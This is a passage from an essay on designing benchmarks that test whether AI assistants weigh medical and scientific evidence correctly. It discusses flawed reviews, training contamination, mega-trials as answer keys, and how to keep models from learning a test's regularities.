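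These benchmarks were not designed to detect vote counting, and their selection of questions may make it harder to see. *MedMeta* kept only meta-analyses whose conclusions a language model judged to be reproducible from the abstracts. This is fair to the models under test, but it probably removed many of the questions on which a tally of abstracts gives the wrong answer. *MetaSyn* also tests the search for papers, and the systems it tested found at most 51% of the studies the reviewers included. If such a system reached the wrong conclusion, it might have counted votes, or it might have correctly weighed an incomplete set of studies. A test for vote counting should therefore give the assistant the papers.

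Published reviews also contain errors. In *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) recalculated 3,902 meta-analyses that included trials later retracted. Removing those trials reversed the direction of the effect in 8.4% of the meta-analyses, changed whether it was statistically significant in 16.0%, and changed its size by more than half in 15.7%. These figures apply only to meta-analyses with retracted trials, so the rates among all reviews must be much lower. According to *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*, reviewers corrected only 5% of systematic reviews after a retraction.

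Double counting affects human reviews too. Senn (2009), in *Overstating the evidence*, found examples in meta-analyses from leading medical journals. In one well-known case, hidden duplicate publications made a treatment's benefit look 23% larger than it was. A benchmark based on a faulty review would penalize an assistant for correctly noticing duplicates or leaving out a retracted trial. Before using a review, a benchmark's developers should at least check its trials against a retraction database and look for reports that share a trial registration number.

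As with MedEvidence, the models may also have read the reviews during training. *MetaSyn* removes each source review from the search results and leaves its title out of the prompt, but concedes that nobody can audit what a model saw in training. A tester can partly check for this by giving the model each question without any papers and dropping the items it still gets right. This would also remove some items the model got right by luck, so the tester should ask each question several times.

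### Later trials and replications as answer keys

A large trial that came after the smaller ones gives a more independent answer. The tester would show the assistant only the earlier papers and ask it to predict the large trial's result. Kastrati, Raeisi-Dehkordi and colleagues (2024), in *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, compared 82 trials of more than 10,000 participants each with meta-analyses of smaller trials on the same questions. The results were similar overall, but the smaller trials published before the large one were more favourable to the treatment.

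The gap is useful for this purpose because small early trials tend to be too favourable, and an assistant that takes this into account should predict a smaller effect than their pooled estimate. The same applies to the large replications in psychology described earlier. Simple pooling would also do badly on such questions, so besides vote counting, they test whether an assistant allows for studies it can't see.

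Large trials are imperfect answer keys too. They may enrol different patients or use a different dose from the earlier trials, which could explain a different result even if the earlier trials were right. There are also few large trials, and they mostly cover a narrow range of medical questions. Few of the 82 trials found a significant effect, so an assistant that always predicted "little or no effect" would score well. An assistant's score is therefore only meaningful when compared with the score from always giving that answer.

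Memory is a problem here too, because large trials are famous and the assistant may already know their results. The only complete solution is to use trials that have not reported yet. A tester could take large trials from a registry, record the assistant's predictions and score them when the results appear. This would take years and produce few test items.

### Whether a model can learn the test

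Simulated literatures avoid most of these problems, and a program can produce thousands of them. But they are much cleaner than real ones. Every invented abstract reports its sample size and estimate, and none omits a failed main outcome or a serious flaw, as real papers sometimes do. An assistant could pass the selorin test by copying nine numbers into a formula and still be unable to evaluate nine real papers. So failing the test would be strong evidence of a problem, but passing it would be much weaker evidence that the assistant can be trusted with real papers.

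Testers could make the items more realistic by starting from real trial reports and changing the treatment's name, the numbers and any identifying details. They could also leave the sample size out of some abstracts, or report the main outcome only in the full text. To answer correctly, the assistant would then sometimes have to open the paper or say that the information is missing.

Developers could also train a model on items like these, deliberately or not, once the method is public. Igoe and colleagues found some evidence of what might result when they trained a model on two of their three areas of biology and tested it on the third. Its probabilities were still about the right size, but it lost much of its ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones. The team suggests that the probabilities may have held up because half the hypotheses were true in every area. The model may have learned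 that proportion from the benchmark instead of learning how to judge evidence.

A model trained on the selorin test could similarly learn that the largest trial is always right. To make that harder, testers should sometimes give the largest trial a serious flaw, so that the correct answer comes from several smaller trials. They should also vary how often the tally is wrong, keep some items private and write new ones for each round of testing. Training a model to handle all these variations would teach it a good deal about weighing evidence. Testers could then use trials that have not yet reported to check how much of that carries over to real papers.
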